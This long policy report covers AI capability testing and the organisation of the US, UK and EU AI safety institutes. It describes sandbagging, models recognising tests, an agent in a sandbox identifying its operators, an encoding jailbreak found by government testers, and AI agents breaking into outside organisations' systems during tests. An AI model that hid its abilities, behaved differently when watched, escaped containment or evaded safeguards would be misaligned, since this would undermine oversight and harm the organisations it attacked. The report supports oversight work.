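A model may fail a test because the testers did not draw out its full ability. UK AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each task in its suite of short cyber tasks to compare results over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the suite's six longest tasks. When the institute removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt. Even at 100 million tokens, the institute expected models to do better on its cyber ranges with a larger budget. A failed test is therefore informative only if the testers disclose how much computing they allowed.

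Scores can also be too high. Test questions and known software flaws end up on the internet, where developers collect training data, so a model may have seen the answers. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, so the drop does not prove that the model had memorised the old ones. But it shows that a perfect score on the public test is a poor guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar flaws.

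Cheating has a similar effect, and UK AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model that finds the answer in a file the testers forgot to remove has not demonstrated the hacking skill they wanted to measure. Testers need to read the record of what the model did before they trust a success.

Most of these tests also involve few attempts. The table gives the range within which the true success rate probably lies, using a standard exact method for 95% intervals:

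| Test | Successes | Observed rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 100% | 74–100% |
| Best closed model on The Last Ones | 7 of 10 | 70% | 35–93% |
| Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3–45% |
| Kimi K3 on the last stage of ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 0% | 0–9% |
| Novices with AI, core laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 | 5.2% | 1–13% |
| Novices without AI, core laboratory tasks | 5 of 76 | 6.6% | 2–15% |

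These ranges cover only chance variation within the same kind of test. How a model would do on a differently built network is a separate and usually larger uncertainty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, gives an example. It reports the model's results on challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the challenges labelled "hard" but only 30% of the "medium" ones, so the human labels did not reliably show how difficult they were for the model. It solved none in the top category, "elite". An official who had read only these results might have been surprised by what the same model did to Zero Energy.

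Results also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six. By late July, four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had also completed it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that UK AISI had expected Zero Energy to go unsolved "for a lot longer" than it did. The five hours in the headline is well below the median of 15.4 hours. UK AISI also found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

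Even an accurate score measures only performance on a task, while harm also depends on the attacker's means and the victim's defences. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had a fully equipped laboratory, which many would-be attackers lack. But they had only eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, and a determined group could take much longer.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a different problem, because a model that knows it is being tested may not behave as it would in real use. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on an experiment with an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the institute's own research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of its operators was and when some of the institute's research had taken place. The experiment does not show how often a model behaves differently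 as a result of such discoveries.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is hard to detect because it looks like a lack of skill. UK AISI compared ten detection methods in an auditing game, in which one team prepared models that might be hiding their abilities and another team tried to tell which ones were. But models prepared to underperform may be easier or harder to catch than models that learned to do so in ordinary training. How often frontier models underperform on purpose in real capability tests is still not well established.

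Sandbagging weakens a reassuring result much more than an alarming one. Suppose that before the test, a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Now suppose instead that half of all dangerous models recognise the test and hide their ability, so that it catches only 45% of them:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | No models hide | Half the dangerous models hide |
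|---|---|---|
| After a reassuring result | 10% | 37% |
| After an alarming result | 95% | 90% |

A test result showing a dangerous skill remains nearly as strong as evidence even if models can hide skills, because a model cannot use a skill it doesn't have. The main exception is a high score obtained by cheating, which testers can usually check for by reading the record of the test.

In tests of conduct, both good and bad results can mislead. A model that detects signs of a test may behave well because those signs suggest it is being watched. It may also respond to an artificial scenario as if it were a game and do things it would not do in real use. Officials should therefore check whether the scenario was believable before relying on either result.

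### Making tests more reliable

Common standards would make results easier to compare. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of institutes, with members including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. At a minimum, a test report should state which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, what tools and computing budget it had and how many times they ran the test. Without those details, a regulator cannot tell whether two scores differ because of the models or because of the testing. Even a common standard cannot ensure that a test is relevant, since two institutes could follow the same method perfectly and both measure the wrong skill.

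More runs would reduce the uncertainty due to chance. Testers need 299 failures in a row to be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, that many runs would cost about $50,000, which is little for a government, but they would take 4,600 hours if done one after another. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that saves computing by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough.

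Trials with people are harder to enlarge. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and a one-sided test like the one Hong and colleagues used. Their trial was less than a third as large.

Testers also benefit from deeper access. With a version of the model that has no safeguards, they can measure its abilities directly. If they can see its internal workings and training records, they have a better chance of detecting sandbagging and finding out if the model has seen the test questions. But access is of little use to testers who lack the time or methods to exploit it, so the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning. Developers in Britain do not have to grant access, and *Guardrails for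 growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain it among the gaps in British oversight.

Monitoring after release can catch problems that the tests missed. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can look for attempted attacks and unusual patterns of use, then tell the testers what to look for. Developers cannot monitor downloaded copies of open-weight models this way, so testing before release matters more for those models. Officials could retest open-weight models as better tools become available, and warn likely targets if the results get worse.

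Some risks arise before there is a finished model to test. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the institute's priorities as of October, argues that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute wants to work with developers on the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent. These are voluntary but could later inform formal standards.

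Models have acted outside test environments, so testing needs containment, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

### Evidence that a test predicts harm

Better methods alone would not establish that a high score means more harm. The most convincing evidence would come from predictions that testers record before a model's release and compare with what happens afterwards. For instance, they could predict that intrusions into similarly protected networks will rise within six months of the public release of a model that can solve Zero Energy, and that models that fail the test will cause no such rise. If scores and intrusions were correlated over several releases, the test would deserve more weight.

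Comparing an evaluation's predictions with real-world harm is difficult. Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, let alone which model. Defences also improve in the meantime. And if officials restrict a model because of a bad result, they may prevent the harm that would have shown the test to be right. Comparing predictions across countries or products with different restrictions would help, but there would be few cases.

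In cybersecurity, researchers can test models in conditions closer to real ones without waiting for crimes. UK AISI's staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a non-public version of their own platform, and the institute reports that they found and fixed several real problems. A larger study could test many models on ranges and, with permission, on the networks of organisations that have security teams. If the models that did best on the ranges also did best against those teams, a range score would be a reasonable warning of danger. UK AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would let it measure how often defenders notice a model in time.

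Nobody can ethically test whether a model's score on biology questions predicts an attack, so researchers have to check the intermediate steps. They could repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with each generation of models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect. If higher-scoring models consistently helped more novices finish the laboratory work, officials could use the cheap question sets as an early warning. If scores rose but laboratory results did not improve, a high score by itself would be a weak reason to restrict a model.

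## How the US institute is organised, staffed and used

CAISI, the US government's main office for testing frontier models, is small, has no permanent director and cannot compel companies to do anything. It is writing guidance on uplift studies. It published a draft on 24 November 2026, and the public can comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.)

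### A testing office in a measurement agency

CAISI belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, which calibrates instruments, keeps reference data and helps industries agree on technical standards. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST to test AI models. In February 2024 the institute launched a consortium with more than 200 members, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had signed up to help, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla had not.

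Early in President Trump's second term, the institute seemed likely to lose many of its staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept it and turned it into CAISI in June 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) recalls that observers expected it to switch from AI safety to speeding up AI. However, it continued to test models.

Its mission did change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the office's current official name, lists six tasks for the office. Several continue the old institute's work, such as writing guidelines, making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The office also compares American models with those of rival countries and checks the foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden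 triggers that change how a model behaves. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

These tasks can conflict. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, and the first two were spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. An office that promotes American models abroad has a reason to criticise them less in public. Publishing full results would ease that worry, because outside experts could check them.

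To bring together the expertise on weapons that is scattered across agencies, the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024 and became its chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
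- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce. They develop tests together and run joint exercises in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. But the taskforce does not decide what happens to a model. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA determines which models count as covered, so the NSA, a member of the taskforce, has more formal authority than the office that chairs it.

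### Staff and money

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the summer of 2026, reports that many people think CAISI has some of the best technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

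If one employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, CAISI's budget of about $15 million would cover roughly 60 people, with nothing left for computing. Experts on loan from other agencies would be additional.

The $15 million has two sources. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to government computer systems. The loan is split across two years. A later Associated Press story, carried by ABC News, puts the budget at $10 million and appears to leave out the loan.

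| Period | Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | First budget | $10 million | Allocated |
| Fiscal 2026 | Appropriation by Congress | Up to $10 million | In force |
| Two years, including 2026 | Technology Modernization Fund loan | $10 million in total | In force |
| Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year | Bill, approved by a House committee in June 2026 |
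| Same bill | Amendment by Representative Jay Obernolte | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
| Through fiscal 2029 | Great American AI Act | $100 million a year | Discussion draft |

Apart from the loan, CAISI had no more money in 2026 than the institute had in 2024, although there were far more frontier models to test and they could do much more. In its first year, Liu's proposal to have federally funded research centres test models would cost two to five times CAISI's entire budget.

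### How CAISI gets to test a model

No law gives CAISI access to an American company's unreleased models, so it relies on voluntary agreements to test them. The EA Crux Project dates the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to 29 August 2024. That November, the American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from 5 May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the administration's AI policy.

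The developer gives CAISI a model before public release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. CAISI gives its findings to the developer, which decides whether to change anything. CAISI may test the model again after release.

By early May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of unreleased advanced models. The total is a poor measure of how thorough the work was, because a quick check of one skill and a month-long study would each count as one evaluation.

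A company can withdraw from such an agreement, offer its model late or restrict what the testers see. CAISI's best protection against this is its usefulness to developers, who get free advice from people with access to government expertise.

### The events of 2026

In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility towards Anthropic was thought to be part of the reason. According to MeriTalk, his replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president of the research nonprofit MITRE.

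The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described them and gave no explanation. NIST's list of CAISI news still had no entry for them in early December. Removing the web section did not itself cancel the agreements, and Transformer's sources said in the summer that CAISI was still testing frontier models.

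In June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's newest models off the market. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer concludes that the evaluation had little influence on the decision. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic. Most of the people who shaped the outcome were political officials and advisers, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. The same month, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed.

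Fall resigned in July, about three months after his appointment, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but did not give CyberScoop a reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as director of NIST on 30 June, according to the standards organisation ANSI (2026), so he took on CAISI as well within about three weeks of starting that job. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that he was still acting director.

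In the same story, two former officials said anonymously that the administration had recently asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. It was already taking a more direct role, as Trump had announced a Super Intelligence Force in September to coordinate federal AI policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

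Some people welcome the arrangement because it might bring CAISI more attention and money. That argument is serious after June, because CAISI had done technical work on a model and then had little say in what happened to the model. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. That risk is greatest if only the White House receives the findings. If CAISI also had to send them to the relevant committees of Congress at the same time, it could still report to the president, and anyone who changed a result would find it harder to do so unnoticed.

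### What CAISI still publishes

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, made the instruction to stop publishing public. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

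The pause was never complete. CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, after the reported instruction and before officials had finished the order's testing framework. NIST's list of CAISI news also includes GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August.

The most likely explanation is that it applies to American models, which developers share with CAISI in confidence. All the models that NIST's list names in connection with CAISI's evaluations since the 2025 relaunch are Chinese. They are several DeepSeek models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 is also Chinese, and its assessment included scores for leading American models only as a comparison. Alternatively, officials may have approved each exception separately, which would leave them free to block an inconvenient report about a Chinese model too.

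Guidance has continued to appear. In January 2026 or soon after, CAISI asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and it has since published work on the statistics of AI tests and on monitoring models after release. In October it issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. They cover five stages:

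1. preparing technical controls and staff;
2. detecting unexpected activity;
3. collecting evidence and shutting the activity down;
4. strengthening containment before the agent resumes work;
5. reporting to affected parties, the government and the public.

The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine the operator's controls. Unlike California's definition, it does not require anyone to be hurt. It also takes CAISI well into loss of control, a subject its list of tasks does not mention by name.

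As of December 2026, CAISI publishes guidance and some assessments of Chinese models, but its findings on new American models stay private. Anyone who wants a government's view of how well GPT-6.2 Astra can attack a network therefore has to read UK AISI's report. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Outsiders have no other way to judge the quality of CAISI's work, but this evidence is weak, because CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not list or could not disclose.

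CAISI could publish a short summary of what it tested, under which conditions and how the model performed, leaving out trade secrets and anything useful to attackers.

### The case for an office without regulatory power

Companies may cooperate with CAISI because it lacks a regulator's powers. If a developer gave a regulator an unprotected model, the regulator could use it as evidence for a penalty. The developer's lawyers would want to check every exchange, and its engineers might hand over only what the law required. A developer risks less by showing CAISI an early version or discussing a flaw it does not yet understand.

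The agreements partly support this argument. Developers lend CAISI unreleased models and often remove the safeguards first, although no law requires either. xAI signed in 2026 after staying out of the consortium in 2024. But by then the White House had become much more interested in frontier models, so xAI may have signed for reasons that had little to do with CAISI's lack of power.

NIST has long worked this way. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide to managing the risk of attacks, and CAISI's October guidance refers to it throughout, so a company that already follows the framework can fit AI incidents into its existing procedures. Voluntary standards can also become harder to ignore when customers insist on them. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate AI products that agencies are considering,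 so developers will find it harder to ignore CAISI's advice if they want to sell to those agencies.

CAISI's weakness is that, as Transformer points out, neither federal officials nor frontier developers have any legal duty to listen to it. It therefore depends on its reputation, which it will struggle to build because it cannot publish its main findings. The Associated Press compares it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets safety standards. CAISI also tests products, but it keeps the data on American models private, and its standards are optional.

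Like CAISI, UK AISI cannot regulate companies, but Transformer judges it to have more influence within its own government than CAISI has. UK AISI's larger budget and close links to senior officials probably account for much of the difference. Congress could therefore strengthen CAISI considerably without giving it the power to penalise companies.

The June restrictions complicate the case for a purely cooperative office. CAISI's parent department, not CAISI itself, imposed them, apparently within days of a CAISI test. A developer deciding whether to share its next model therefore cannot be sure that testing will lead only to advice. Clear rules on who may see the results and how they may use them would protect cooperation better than CAISI's lack of formal power does.

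### Writing CAISI into law

CAISI's responsibilities are not yet set by statute, which is why a commerce secretary could change its name and mission. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish it in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. According to Transformer, the greater stability should help CAISI attract staff.

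That is probably right, since an expert who can earn far more at an AI company may hesitate to join an office that the next secretary could abolish. But legal status alone would not have kept Burns in his job or given CAISI a say in the June decision. To prevent a repeat, Congress could give the director a fixed term, require CAISI to publish summaries of its evaluations, and require officials who restrict a model to explain how they considered CAISI's findings. The last requirement would create a record for Congress and the courts, though CAISI still would not make the decision.

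The bill would authorise a modest $20 million a year, which Congress may or may not later provide. That would be double the 2026 appropriation but only a third more than CAISI has with the loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this money the office could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million insufficient. At the committee's meeting he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it because he could not yet say how much CAISI needed. Transformer's sources say a House rule also stopped the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The chairman, Brian Babin, supports a higher figure and promised to work on it.

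If Congress wants CAISI to test every important model, as OpenAI has proposed, there is a strong case for giving it much more than $20 million. Going straight to $100 million is harder to justify, because that is almost seven times the present budget and an office that had three directors in four months would find it hard to hire and supervise so many new people at once. The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" that CAISI may employ. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too. If the cap stays low, extra money would go to computing and contractors, and CAISI would still be short of expert staff.

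### Moving it out of NIST

Some lawmakers want to move CAISI as well. The Great American AI Act would have taken it out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing the private auditors known as IVOs. That would have made CAISI partly a regulator, giving companies more reason to take it seriously but less reason to confide in it. The FRONTIER Act, from the same sponsors, would give the licensing to a new under secretary, so CAISI could advise on test methods without licensing auditors itself.

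Others have discussed housing the institute in a department other than Commerce. Their main objection to Commerce is that its purpose is to promote economic growth, which may conflict with issuing a warning that would delay a valuable product. Transformer reports that lawmakers have considered three alternatives. The Energy Department has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. The Department of War understands military uses of AI, and the State Department has experience in diplomacy.

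Of these, Energy is the most natural home for a testing office. Its laboratories already work on nuclear weapons and have secure computers, and ten of them joined the TRAINS taskforce at the start. But CAISI can use much of their expertise through the taskforce without moving to the department. The Department of War would bring CAISI closer to the NSA, but it would also put civilian testing under a department that wants to use the most powerful models itself. The State Department could help negotiate joint tests with other countries, though that is a small part of CAISI's work.

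A move would also have drawbacks. CAISI would leave an agency that companies are used to working with, and some staff might leave during the reorganisation. Moving CAISI also would not have solved the main problem in June, when the dispute over Anthropic's models extended well beyond the Commerce Department to the White House.

The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of whether CAISI should move from NIST to another Commerce Department office or become a separate agency within the department, and whether it needs more money and authority. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

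## How the institutes of the UK, the EU and other countries are organised

The UK AI Security Institute has no more power over developers than CAISI, but it has several times the money and more direct access to the head of government. The European Union, by contrast, has put its model evaluators inside the body that can fine developers. Most other national institutes are small and mainly do research or write guidance.

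### A research lab inside a British ministry

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is also responsible for promoting the British AI industry. UK AISI calls itself "a startup in the government", and its leaders come from both government and the technology sector. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor.

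Because Leung holds both jobs, an alarming result can reach the prime minister without passing through several layers of officials. CAISI had no comparable channel in June, when political advisers decided what to do about Anthropic's models. The drawback is that Leung is responsible for much of the testing while also advising the prime minister, whose policies the results might reflect badly on.

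Beaumont's background also connects the institute to the intelligence agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, helped review the design of the Zero Energy range. People who defend real networks can tell the institute whether a simulated one is realistic, and can use its findings to prepare for new kinds of attack.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams with people from the prime minister's office, the security services and private companies. It pays more than the civil service normally does. In 2025 it advertised its most senior research posts at up to about £145,000, including a technical allowance on top of the basic salary. That is still far less than a leading AI company pays, so the institute also appeals to public duty. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, describes his colleagues as people who "answered the call".

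Their research covers cyberattacks, safeguards, alignment, control of misaligned systems, autonomy, human influence and society's resilience. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an afternoon in May when four experts tested a chatbot's safeguards by trying to get it to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. In June the human influence team released a benchmark in five languages that tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

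UK AISI receives £66 million a year and has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. The computing access helps most with the institute's own research and its work on open-weight models, since closed models usually run on their developers' machines. The institute depends on developers for access to closed models, which they provide before release under voluntary arrangements. According to DSIT's accounts for 2025 to 2026, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

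### How it influences developers

UK AISI cannot make a company fix anything, so it has to find flaws that the company wants to know about. In September 2025 OpenAI described how this worked for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the internal reasoning of its safety monitor. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI fixed software, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

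Anthropic gave a similar account that month. It said government testers had found a universal jailbreak (a method that works on many different forbidden requests) that hid harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards because patching this one method would have left similar ones open. It credited the British and American institutes together, so outsiders cannot tell which found the flaw.

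In both cases the developer got free help from expert attackers and could tell customers that a government had tested the product. These benefits would probably not persuade a developer to delay a release by three months or abandon a profitable feature. The examples also come from the companies, which have no reason to publicise the findings they ignored.

UK AISI can also put pressure on developers by publishing results on named American models, as it did with the two Astra models in December. A developer that stopped cooperating might still face this pressure, because the institute can test released models as a customer. But the institute would then have to work around the model's safeguards, and it would learn about the model no earlier than anyone else.

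### The gap between London and Washington

Transformer reported in the summer that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. This is hard to verify because the British figure of more than 100 covers only technical staff, and the United States publishes no equivalent figure.

The British institute's annual budget of £66 million is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, almost six times the $15 million that CAISI has this year. It is nearly nine times CAISI's budget without the temporary loan. The British institute also funds outside researchers, with more than £15 million in grants so far. Even if £15 million of a single year's budget had gone to grants, the remaining £51 million would be about four and a half times CAISI's budget.

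The gap may narrow, because the website veda.ng reports that the request for CAISI in fiscal 2027 was $27 million, which would leave UK AISI with a little over three times as much. Neither ratio measures the quality of the work, and CAISI's budget does not include the cost of the experts and secure laboratories it can borrow from other agencies.

The two institutes' output is even harder to compare because they count different things. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, while the British total is more than 30 models, and one model may go through several evaluations.

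### A testing office inside a regulator

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, it has more than 125 staff in six units, only one of which works on AI safety. Other units promote innovation, robotics and the use of AI in health care. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cites an answer to the European Parliament that puts the total at more than 140, with more than 40 in the safety unit. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds.

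The unit is small for its job. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 77 models would pass the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2026, or almost two for each person in the unit. UK AISI can choose which models to examine, whereas the AI Office is responsible for every model the law covers.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. The first is to demand documents and information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of its request. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand.

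The Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes this power unusually broad by letting the Commission request access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to the level the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A company that could watch the tests might learn which dangers the regulator was looking for, or adjust the model to pass.

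Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers a remedy during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make that promise binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider broke the law.

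The fourth power is to fine providers. The Commission can fine a provider for obstruction even if its model is harmless. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing.

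### Experts, contractors and hiring

The AI Office relies on outsiders for much of its technical knowledge. The European Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for renewable 24-month terms. They advise on how to classify and evaluate models, and can alert the office to a systemic risk. Most are academics, and no country may have more than three members. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the members include Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about loss of control and self-improving AI.

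Contractors do some of the testing. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in six lots. Five covered specific risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covered software for testing agents. The Commission can also draw up a standing list of experts to carry out evaluations, or directly appoint members of the scientific panel to do so.

When the Commission appoints an evaluator, it must consider any contracts the person has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object if it thinks the evaluator is not independent. These rules are sensible but will be awkward to apply. Several panel members work for organisations that test models for the big developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, and that experience is much of why they are useful, so a strict reading of the rules would leave few qualified people.

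Hiring permanent experts has been difficult too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in its first two rounds and attracted some respected researchers, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND. But EU institutions pay fixed salary grades and normally hire only EU citizens, which excludes most people who have worked at an American frontier developer. In summer 2026 the office advertised for about 40 contract agents to work on enforcement, according to veda.ng. If they all joined the safety unit, its staff would nearly double.

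### The first investigations

The office began using its new powers within about ten weeks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three other organisations.

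*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Its formal requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so a company that received one was not necessarily under suspicion.

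In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

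In September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had found information online and guessed passwords, apparently treating the companies as part of the exercise. Three of the largest developers reported such incidents in one summer, which gives the Commission reason to treat containment as an industry-wide problem.

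### Whether the law covers a test that goes wrong

The investigations may fail on a question of scope. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

The companies have a good argument that the exemption protects them. Recital 25, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that lawmakers wanted to respect scientific freedom and that the exemption extends to research aimed at a commercial product. The European Commission's published guidance also tells businesses that the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before release. The Commission would have to justify fining a company that relied on this guidance.

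Supporters of enforcement have at least three replies. One is that a test stops being a laboratory test once the model attacks a live server. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exception for real-world testing applies to an escape. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. This definition seems to describe planned testing, and nobody at OpenAI planned the attack on Hugging Face.

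Another reply depends on whether the model was already on sale. MLex describes the OpenAI models as unreleased, but The Next Web identifies one of the two as Sol, then the company's flagship. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, the exemption for testing before release would not cover OpenAI's test of it. The exemption could therefore apply to one model and not the other, even though both took part in the same attack.

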